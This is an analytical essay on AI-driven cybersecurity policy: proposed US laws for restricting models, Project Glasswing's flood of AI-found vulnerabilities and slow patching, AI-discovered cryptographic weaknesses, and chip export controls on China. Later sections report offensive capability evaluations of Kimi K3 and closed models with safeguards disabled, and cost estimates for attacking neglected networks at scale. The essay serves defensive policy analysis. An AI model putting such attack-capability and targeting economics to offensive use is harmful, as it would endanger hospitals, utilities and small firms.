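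The bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), would let the Secretary protect defenders, though it doesn't explicitly exempt them. The Secretary could limit an order to certain people, uses or channels of access. In June, such an order could have restricted security work on Fable 5 without affecting its other uses or vetted Mythos 5 users. The Secretary would also have to describe the danger, explain any fix that would remove it, and state the conditions for ending the order.

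A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. These limits wouldn't have shortened the June shutdown, which lasted less than three weeks. An expedited hearing might have shortened it, because the Secretary would have had to justify the order at the hearing. The developer could then go to court.

The FRONTIER Act covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the summary mentions a power to raise this threshold but none to lower it. Like other fixed limits, it would therefore miss a growing number of dangerous models as training methods improve. Anthropic (2026) recognized this problem in its June policy framework, which proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and suggested that a threshold based on models' abilities might eventually make more sense.

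Anthropic's leaked draft gives developers much more protection from the government. The court would decide "without deference" to the Commerce Department and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

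The draft would also override some state AI laws and bar other agencies from suspending a model. Hashim argues that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. After the criticism, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

The FRONTIER Act could keep a safe model offline for weeks because of a mistaken order, whereas Anthropic's draft could leave a dangerous model online while lawyers prepare a case. A compromise would let the Commerce Secretary act immediately but require a court to approve any order lasting more than a few days. This would work especially well for hacking models, because defenders are worse off each day a model is offline. There is more reason to keep a model offline during the dispute if it could help someone make a pathogen.

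This would help only if officials had to follow the new procedure. The FRONTIER Act would provide the only federal power to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but the June letter was based partly on the danger that foreign military-intelligence services would use the models. An administration could make that argument again unless Congress also clarified whether using a model counts as an export.

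LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee. In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune have been drafting a separate bill, which Semafor considered the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Disagreements with Anthropic have since put the Senate agreement on hold, according to a Punchbowl report summarized by Newsquawk.

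## Using the time to harden systems

Using an AI model to find a software flaw makes nobody safer until a repaired version is running on the machines that need it. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, rank it against the others, write and test a fix, release it and get it installed. In 2026 AI made finding flaws very fast, but most of the later steps were still limited by how fast people could work.

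### From a flaw to a safe machine

By late May 2026, about six weeks after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic and roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.

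Someone has to reproduce a flaw to confirm it. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the 6,202 suspected flaws. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. AI can do part of this work too. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a system in which the model has to write and run a test that triggers the suspected bug, which filters out most mistaken guesses before an engineer sees them.

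Claude was worse at ranking findings by severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's severity ratings with those the software's maintainers gave the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. At Claude's rate, a maintainer with 40 reports would see about 37 marked high or critical, which is little help in deciding what to fix first.

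Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Ee and Kraprayoon think AI has so far sped up fixes much less than discovery. Testing takes time because a bad fix can do more damage than the flaw. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. Once a fix is released, every organization that uses the software has to test it on its own systems and find a time to install it, which is hard for a hospital that never closes.

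### What early users fixed

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mythos Preview found 271 of them, including 180 that Mozilla rated high, its top rating for bugs that nobody is known to have exploited. Some of the bugs Mozilla fixed with AI help were 15 or 20 years old.

After Anthropic sent Mozilla a first batch of bugs in February, Mozilla's engineers built their own system for finding bugs around an older public model, Opus 4.6. When they got Mythos Preview, they only had to swap the models. Even so, more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. In the logs, the model repeatedly tried one kind of attack and failed, because Mozilla had earlier changed Firefox's design to block all attacks of that kind instead of fixing individual bugs.

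The results in open-source software look much worse, though people disagree about how much. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record by November 2, of which 217 were marked fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked this against Anthropic's dashboard and found 629 fixes. The dashboard count is higher because maintainers often repair a flaw without answering the report. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects, so about 12% of the reported findings had a fix.

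VulnCheck also says that Anthropic's record gained nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes in the eight weeks before November 2. The dashboard instead shows fixes rising by 208, from 421 to 629, which is still only one fix for every 57 new findings. At that pace, maintainers would need more than three years to work through the reports they already have. Some of those reports will turn out to be duplicates or harmless, so the real backlog is smaller.

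Maintainers have to sort out which reported flaws are real. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used file-transfer program curl, spent hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos and found one minor flaw. According to VulnCheck, the curl project later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, accepted six as minor and had yet to assess nine. *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026) explains that unpaid volunteers do most of this work for JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. The team that coordinates the work for the OpenJS Foundation stopped all security work from September 17 to October 6 to rest, but still published a record 34 flaws that September.

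In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found it "fishy" that almost nothing had been patched by May and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Maintainers had by then patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic had already explained that most of the reports were less than 90 days old, which is the time developers usually get to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it. By November that explanation no longer applied to the older reports, and the delay was probably due mainly to overloaded maintainers.

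None of these counts includes what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and Anthropic sells the model that finds them, so both have a reason to present the figures in their own favor. Outsiders can't tell how many of the partners' 10,000 serious flaws are still unfixed.

### After the fix comes out

Publishing a fix also helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now build working attacks from such public clues, so keeping the details secret for a while protects users less than it used to. The automated attack system that Google found in November worked this way.

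In October 2026, many programs needed an urgent update because of Node2Shell, a flaw in the compression software Brotli. Gascón's newsletter of October 25 described a week of hurried patching for this and other problems. Two days later, *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)* (Zorz, 2026) reported that attackers were exploiting Node2Shell. Defenders may therefore have only days to patch a flaw in a widely used program.

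Attackers exploit few published flaws. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 of them and knows of attacks on two. Maintainers may have fixed the others in time, or attackers may have had easier ways in. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the AI-run campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

A simple calculation shows how much the installation step matters. Suppose organizations patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 30 days. After 90 days, half of a half of a half is left, or 12.5%. Now suppose that a share *u* of the machines never gets the fix, because the manufacturer has closed or nobody knows the machine is there. The share still exposed after *t* days is

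$$E(t) = u + (1-u)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/30}$$

| Days since the fix | Exposed if every machine eventually gets it | Exposed if 10% never do |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 85% | 87% |
| 30 | 50% | 55% |
| 90 | 12.5% | 21% |
| 180 | 1.6% | 11% |
| 360 | 0.02% | 10% |

Extending the window from 90 to 180 days removes almost all the remaining risk in the first case and about half of it in the second. A further 180 days protects only slightly more than 1% of the machines. Cutting the never-patched share from 10% to 5% would protect almost 5%, however long the restriction lasted.

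The first row is more worrying for anyone who relies on restricting access to models. If attackers can turn a published fix into a working attack within a week, 85% of the machines are still vulnerable at that point, even if every owner eventually patches. Keeping the best model away from attackers gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before anyone else knows about them. But it protects machines still waiting for the fix only if attackers can't use the models they already have to derive an attack from it.

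Installing patches faster helps in both cases. If organizations patched half the remaining machines every 15 days, they would reach the 180-day figures in 90 days. Automatic updates can be much faster, which is one reason browsers are easier to protect than factories.

### Organizations that can't keep up

Many of the machines that never get a fix belong to hospitals, water utilities and small firms. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call these institutions "trailing-edge organizations". They depend on old software, have few security staff and install updates slowly. Some have neglected the problem, but others made a fairly sensible bet that no skilled attacker would bother with them.

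AI makes that bet worse by lowering the cost of an attack. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in March 2026 Britain's NCSC found that the best public models could complete more than half of a realistic simulated attack on a company network, and that a full attempt cost about £65. At that price, attempting to attack 1,000 small organizations would cost £65,000, roughly a year's pay for one experienced security specialist. None of the models finished the attack, but a small organization may have fewer defenses than the simulated company.

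Murphy and Stone add that catching up with today's best defenders won't be enough, because attackers will also build their attacks sooner after a flaw becomes known. For a utility that takes six months to install an update, even catching up would be a big improvement.

Early access to a model does little for such an organization, because it usually didn't write its own software and can't repair the flaws the model finds. But it can disconnect old machines from the internet, require a second proof of identity at login and keep logs to detect intruders. These measures work against flaws nobody has found yet. In the example above, isolating half of the machines that can't be patched does about as much good as patching them.

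ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research, is spending more than $40 million on a program called UPGRADE to build tools that find and patch security flaws in hospital equipment. One team is building digital copies of hospital systems so that engineers can test fixes without putting patients at risk. The money comes to less than $7,000 for each of the roughly 6,000 US hospitals, so it can pay for developing the tools but not for installing and running them everywhere.

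Ee and Kraprayoon want something closer to Operation Warp Speed, the American program that paid for Covid vaccines before anyone knew they would work. Governments would choose the sectors to protect first, promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, and send engineers to install them. They think the market won't do this alone, since small utilities are scattered customers with little money. Sending engineers seems the most important part, because these organizations have so few staff.

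In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that defenders had "a limited window" before AI-enabled attacks would become much more common. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes the window as a matter of months. A hospital that budgets a year ahead and keeps its scanners for a decade can do very little in that time without outside help.

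### Weaknesses in the mathematics

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced a problem that will take much longer to fix. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, and did not publish their methods or name the affected algorithms. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

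Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network and check each other's identity. It relies on calculations that are easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse. The two main kinds in use are RSA, based on multiplying large prime numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography. A large enough quantum computer could break both. The US standards institute NIST has therefore published "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are not affected by the new weaknesses.

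On December 2, the NSA and two other US government offices said that AI companies' discoveries affected "some cryptography currently in use". Outsiders soon began guessing which cryptography they meant. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, looked at what the NSA advised people to replace. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his conclusion that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, while RSA might work as a stopgap. Neither company has confirmed this.

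Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature method, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Anthropic could publish those attacks because they didn't affect any system in use. Publishing the method in December would have given attackers a way to attack systems that nobody could replace in 90 days.

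Cryptography is slow to replace because it is built into so many things. An organization has to find every place it uses the old algorithms, and both ends of a connection have to support the new ones. Some equipment can't be updated at all. The NSA therefore advises organizations to start with an inventory and to decide what to do about devices that can't be patched, Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

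Deadlines for switching to post-quantum cryptography had already moved up before the announcement. An executive order brought the date for federal agencies forward from 2035 to 2030, and Google had set itself a deadline of 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), the two companies and six other large ones, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, urged everyone to switch as soon as possible.

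It is unclear how long the secret will hold. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third could do so once it has a comparable model. If the usual four-month lag between the best closed and open-weight models applied here, others might find weaknesses around the time Anthropic and OpenAI finish their own migration, years before the federal deadline. They could take longer, since an average lag in general ability is weak evidence about one very hard mathematical problem, or less time, because they now know that weaknesses exist.

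Spies can also record encrypted traffic today and read it later, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting it. If a migration takes *M* years, the data has to stay secret for *S* years and attackers need *A* years to break the old cryptography, some of the data is at risk whenever

$$M + S > A$$

If medical records must stay private for 20 years and attackers will be able to break their encryption in two years, no migration can protect the traffic already recorded. An organization that finishes migrating in six months exposes another six months of traffic, and one that takes four years exposes eight times as much. But forging a signature next year doesn't usually help an attacker who needed it today, so it makes sense to replace the methods for agreeing on secret keys before those for signatures.

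Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns that a rushed migration will cost more than a planned one and can take important systems down. On December 3 NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring the old standards, but it named no algorithms either. Keeping the methods secret is easy to defend, but withholding the names is harder to justify, because administrators need them to decide what to replace first and attackers can read Valsorda's guess as easily as anyone. If his guess is wrong, though, official silence still helps keep the right names from attackers.

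Soghoian also opposes stopping AI research on cryptography. He cites a December 6 Reuters report that the NSA had already shut down such work at the AI companies and wanted security clearances and a "first look" at any future findings. A halt at American companies would not bind Chinese ones, and it could leave the new standards less thoroughly tested. On November 30, Anthropic published research that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two of those standards. The company said this posed no practical danger, and outside cryptographers agreed. Defenders are better off learning about such a weakness now than after they have moved all their systems to the new standards.

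In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), had argued that there "could not be a better time" for AI to get good at this kind of work, because the world was changing its cryptography anyway. That is a good argument for finding weaknesses early, but it is less reassuring for organizations that had planned to finish the change in 2030. They would benefit from choosing systems that let them replace the algorithm again.

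### Vaccines take longer than patches

Defenses against a new pathogen take even longer to develop. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and the first large Western regulators authorized a vaccine that December. Those 11 months were a record, helped by years of earlier work on related viruses and enormous public spending. Factories then needed many more months to make enough doses.

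If an open-weight model could help someone design a pathogen four months after the best closed model could, even a vaccine program that matched this record would finish seven months late, and it would have to start without knowing which pathogen to expect. Governments don't need to know the pathogen to invest in defenses that work against many, such as stocks of good masks, cleaner indoor air and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine, and they can pay for these before any model is dangerous.

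Time alone doesn't produce these defenses. Ee and Kraprayoon give the example of China, which largely kept Covid out for about two years. Its vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones and too few elderly people took them, so a wave of deaths followed when China lifted its restrictions.

### Whether wider access would work faster

The best evidence for Ferren's view that as many defenders as possible should have access comes from Anthropic's own figures. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool built on public models, business customers used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day. The open-source projects Anthropic scanned patched fewer than four a day. The businesses were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for a volunteer to respond. Many of their flaws may have been minor, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but the difference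 is very large.

Mozilla also found many bugs with a public model before it had Mythos Preview. Cornelißen runs a small scanning project that checks each finding and includes proof in every report. It has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, and 80% of them now have a fix. He has a reason to present the project favorably, and a small project can choose easy cases. Still, careful reports from an ordinary model seem to lead to more fixes than a large number of reports from a better one.

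This supports giving broad access to people who can repair the code, and making tools that write and test fixes widely available. It doesn't support giving everyone the most capable hacking model, because criminals could use the model to build attacks from each new fix before most machines had installed it. Developers could widen access to repair tools quickly and hold back the ability to build working attacks until more of the fixes are installed.

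Wider access would do less for the other two problems. It might help more people find weaknesses in old cryptography, but they couldn't replace the equipment that uses it. For pathogens, it could speed up research on treatments, but anyone misusing the model might need to succeed only once, and that could happen long before a vaccine reached the public.

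## Judging whether the restrictions work, and what they cost

Whether the American restrictions on China are working depends on which gap one measures. American companies have many times more computing power than Chinese ones, but their best public models are only months ahead. The difference may be even smaller for an attacker with easy targets.

### The gap in compute

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centers. Cottier and Bye (2026), writing for Epoch AI in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its computing power from satellite images. They used the cooling equipment on the roofs to work out how much power each building's computers can draw. They excluded buildings with little cooling, since AI servers produce a lot of heat. Four buildings remained, of which three seemed to be running. They inferred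 from Huawei's sales over time that these held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

Horinger's computing capacity comes to about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000, or 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 in early 2028, an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

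Chip production is a better basis for comparing China and the United States than the size of individual sites, because a country can have many medium-sized sites. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its expected output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

Much of that output depends on foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that 430,000 of the chips use high-bandwidth memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in by 2025, and another 80,000 use newly smuggled memory. Together, these chips provide about two-fifths of the computing power Huawei will produce this year. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

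The gap is smaller for running models, where memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. At the $20,000 price Epoch AI assumes, Huawei's new Ascend 950DT would match Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar. According to the technology site TechNode, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. DeepSeek also plans a gigawatt-scale cluster of 950DTs, according to Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. At Horinger's power efficiency, a gigawatt would support about 480,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Colossus 2's total.

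Training on Chinese chips is harder. Epoch AI describes their software as buggy and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. But the Chinese delivery company Meituan says it has trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If it is true, Chinese hardware can already support large training runs, though at a higher cost.

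Counting only Huawei's output also leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies own, smuggle or rent. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of a million H100s abroad in 2026. That is more than Huawei will make this year. The report forecast that rentals would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but it came out three weeks before the United States restricted these rentals.

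### The gap in capability

Epoch AI measures capability with an index that combines many tests into one score. One can estimate China's lag by taking a Chinese model's score and checking how long ago an American model first reached it. Epoch AI's seven-month average, mentioned earlier, uses this method and covers 2023 to the end of 2025. The lag ranged from four to 14 months in that period.

Any single estimate of the lag is quite uncertain. DeepSeek's V3.2, released on December 1, 2025, scored 144.6, a level OpenAI's o3 had passed seven and a half months earlier, in April. But the confidence interval for V3.2's score runs from 141.0 to 147.2. At the low end, the comparison would be with o3-mini from January, and at the high end with xAI's Grok 4 from July. The lag could therefore be from five to ten months, even before allowing for errors in the American scores.

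The lag seems to have shortened in 2026. The best open-weight models were four months behind, and most of them are Chinese, so the best Chinese models can't have been much further behind. Then in late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

Percentages can make the gap look smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index found a gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models trail by an average of eight points, which is about 5% of GPT-5's score of 150. But eight points is also roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

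All these estimates compare models the public can use. American developers have stronger models they haven't released, so their real lead is probably longer. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, though they have less computing power to build them.

### The gap in what attackers can do

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in July 2026, just before Moonshot was due to release the weights. The test therefore assessed a model that attackers would soon be able to download.

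ExploitBench, one of the two main tests in UK AISI / CAISI (2026), gives a model 41 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 JavaScript engine and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32%, ahead of the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, at 24%. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best closed models achieved this on about 20 flaws and K3 on none.

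The other test was to take over a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5.

K3 succeeded completely in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models succeeded in six and seven. With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, and the rate for the model with six successes could be anywhere from 26% to 88%, so the ranges overlap. The browser result is firmer, since K3 had no successes in 41 tasks. Its true rate there is probably below 9%, if other flaws of this kind are similarly difficult.

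A second evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, also found K3 weak on the hardest problems. K3 made some progress on the most difficult set but produced no verified solutions. K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long attacks.

But the gap is smaller for most attackers than in these tests, because the testers turned off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capabilities. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, whereas K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Anyone without vetted access may therefore find K3 more useful than a more capable model that refuses.

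The simulated network also had no active defenders and didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms, so it represents a neglected office network fairly well but a bank's network poorly. If K3 succeeds one time in ten, a criminal who tries 1,000 neglected networks can expect to take over about 100 of them. With a closed model that succeeds 65% of the time, the criminal could expect about 650. The criminal may be satisfied with 100, but a spy who needs one well-defended target has much more use for the better model.

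### Why the gaps don't prove that controls work

Judging what the restrictions achieved requires knowing how far behind China would be without them. American companies might have led anyway. They had the most advanced chips at home, and the AI Index put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion. Epoch AI's comparison doesn't help settle this because it starts in 2023, after the first chip controls.

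The delay formula used earlier gives a rough idea of how much the answer depends on this guess. If a Chinese developer has 1/*k* of the leader's compute now and would have had 1/*k*₀ without controls, the share of the lag that the controls caused is

$$1 - \frac{\ln k_0}{\ln k}$$

If the controls didn't change how fast methods improve or how fast compute grows, those rates drop out of the calculation. Suppose the developer has a tenth of the leader's compute and is seven months behind.

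| Compute it would have had without controls | Share of the lag due to controls | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Half the leader's | 70% | 4.9 |
| A third | 52% | 3.7 |
| A fifth | 30% | 2.1 |
| A tenth | 0% | 0 |

The seven-month lag alone doesn't show how much the controls mattered, because that depends on how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. Someone who thinks they would have bought nearly as many as American companies will attribute most of the lag to the controls, while someone who thinks they lacked the money will attribute very little of it to them.

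A short lag doesn't prove that chip limits are useless either, because China has partly offset them with chips designed to stay under the limits, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and stockpiled memory. If these workarounds explain the short lag, blocking them could lengthen it.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, makes it even harder to isolate the effect of chips. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of distilling American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes this as partly an attempt to offset the chip limits.

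A White House official said that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by using banned Nvidia chips and distilling American models, Stan (2026) reports in *White House*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. If the official is right, K3 is weak evidence of what China could do without American chips and models.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might even explain K3's weakness at hacking. Closed models refuse many requests to build attacks, so K3 would have had few good examples to learn from. In that case, the safeguards on American models would explain more of the hacking gap than the chip controls do. This is plausible, but nobody outside Moonshot knows exactly what K3 was trained on.

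### What Chinese developers report

The best evidence of what the restrictions cause comes from developers whose access changed suddenly. In November 2026, Moonshot expected that losing all its computing power abroad would lengthen the interval between its major models from six months to a year or more, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In that case, its next big model, Kimi K4, would arrive around mid-2027.

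Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia in the week the United States announced its rule on rented chips, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. A B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in late November, according to one price index. At that price and the 40% utilization assumed earlier, $150 million would pay for about 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is nearly 20 times the compute Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-R1, so the rule seems to have stopped, or at least postponed, a substantial amount of training.

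The index had been $7.72 at the end of October, and Asian data centers were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Both facts suggest the rule reduced Chinese demand, though the price could have fallen for other reasons.

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was late too. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion weights, in November. One person familiar with the company blamed part of the delay on better safeguards against distillation, and said the new rental rule could push the release into 2027. The rule can't have caused the first part of the delay, because Z.ai was already behind schedule.

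Moonshot and Z.ai are both adapting. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that Moonshot switched to distilling Google and Meta models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy. Moonshot is also trying to rent more chips in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai has partly opened a data center that uses Chinese chips. In the meantime, it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights. The company says the model performs like models three or four times that size.

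These reports come from unnamed people, and a company that wants government help or cheaper chips has reason to describe the shortage as serious. A forecast of a slower release is also weaker evidence than an actual slowdown. Still, complaints about computing power predate the November rule. In January, eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reported industry doubts about closing the compute gap.

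DeepSeek's users noticed a shortage of computing power. In November the company capped daily use and cut off long conversations for people who don't pay, according to *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026). Rapid growth in demand could produce the same limits without export controls, but a company that could freely buy Nvidia chips would find it easier to handle that growth.

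### What the restrictions cost

Nvidia's H20 sales fell by $4 billion in one quarter of 2025, when it sold none of the chips in China, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The drop equaled about 12% of the $33.8 billion in revenue from Nvidia's data center computing business that quarter. That revenue still grew 50% from a year earlier, and Nvidia sold about $650 million worth of H20s to customers outside China.

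Allowing sales also has drawbacks. CFR estimates that if the United States sold China three million H200s in a year, China would gain an amount of computing power it could not produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. The chips would equal more than three years of Huawei's output at its 2026 rate. At $25,000 each, they would bring in $75 billion, which most American companies would struggle to replace quickly, but selling them would greatly shorten China's delay.

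**Faster Chinese substitution.** Huang has warned that chip bans help Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei's production to nearly double in 2026, from 800,000 chips in 2025. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train some. It also notes that China had been developing its own chips for years before the AI boom, so not all of this progress is a reaction to American rules.

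Huawei put off selling AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeded its supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). Nvidia and AMD therefore don't yet face much competition from Huawei outside China. That could change in the 2030s if guaranteed sales at home pay for better Chinese factories, so the restrictions' possible cost to Nvidia and AMD is easy to underestimate now.

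Even the $313 million budget that the White House requested for BIS, which enforces the restrictions, is less than a tenth of the H20 sales Nvidia lost in one quarter. Companies bear most of the remaining cost by checking customers and giving up business, and nobody has published a reliable total.

Restrictions can encourage wider use of Chinese open models. A developer without enough chips to serve millions of users has good reason to build efficient models and publish the weights, so that users can run them on their own machines. Hugging Face links the growing use of such models to the changing supply of chips. It has an interest in their success because it is a leading host for open models, but its reasoning makes sense. The June 2026 order that cut off Anthropic's customers gave foreign governments another reason to use models that the US government can't withdraw. As a result, American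 developers lose customers and influence, and attackers get better free models.

Chinese companies have other reasons to publish weights, including some foreign customers' distrust of services hosted in China, so it is hard to say how much of this shift the chip controls caused.

### How to tell who is right

Supporters of the controls can argue that the real test has only just begun. Until November 2026, Chinese developers could legally rent about a million H100s' worth of computing power, and Huawei was still using up foreign memory. Both sources are now running out, just as AI companies need more compute to serve customers and do research. Even when Chinese developers find better methods, American ones can usually apply them with far more chips. On this view, Chinese models will fall further behind once Chinese companies can no longer make up for the compute gap by renting computing power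 or smuggling chips.

Critics can point out that supporters have been able to say something similar after every loophole since 2022, yet Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier. Moonshot is already trying new suppliers and new models to copy. The controls also guarantee Huawei a market, and each year gives Chinese chipmakers more time to replace the American technology that makes the controls possible.

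The next year should help decide between these views, because the limits on rented chips will apply to existing data centers from February. If a lack of computing power is holding Chinese developers back, companies that rent abroad should slow down more than those with their own data centers. Moonshot and Z.ai make a useful comparison because better safeguards against distillation affect both, but Moonshot depends more on foreign rentals.

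For example, if Moonshot's interval between major releases grew by six months and Z.ai's by two, the four-month difference would be a rough estimate of the extra effect on Moonshot. It would probably understate the rule's full effect, since Z.ai expects the rule to slow it down as well. Two companies are also a very small sample. Because a developer can release a weaker model on schedule, the comparison should use scores on independent tests as well as release dates. If both companies kept their old pace and stayed four months behind, the critics would have a much stronger case.

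If Huawei's output stays near 1% of Nvidia's once it depends on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the controls on chipmaking equipment and memory are working. A rise to 5% or 10% by 2028 would suggest that Chinese substitutes are overcoming the controls, unless smuggled parts account for the increase.

For security, the key date is when an open-weight model matches what the best closed models could do in July 2026, when they succeeded in six or seven of every ten attempts on the simulated network and achieved code execution on about half of the browser flaws. If that happens by early 2027, defenders will have had well under a year to prepare, however large the gap in chips still is.
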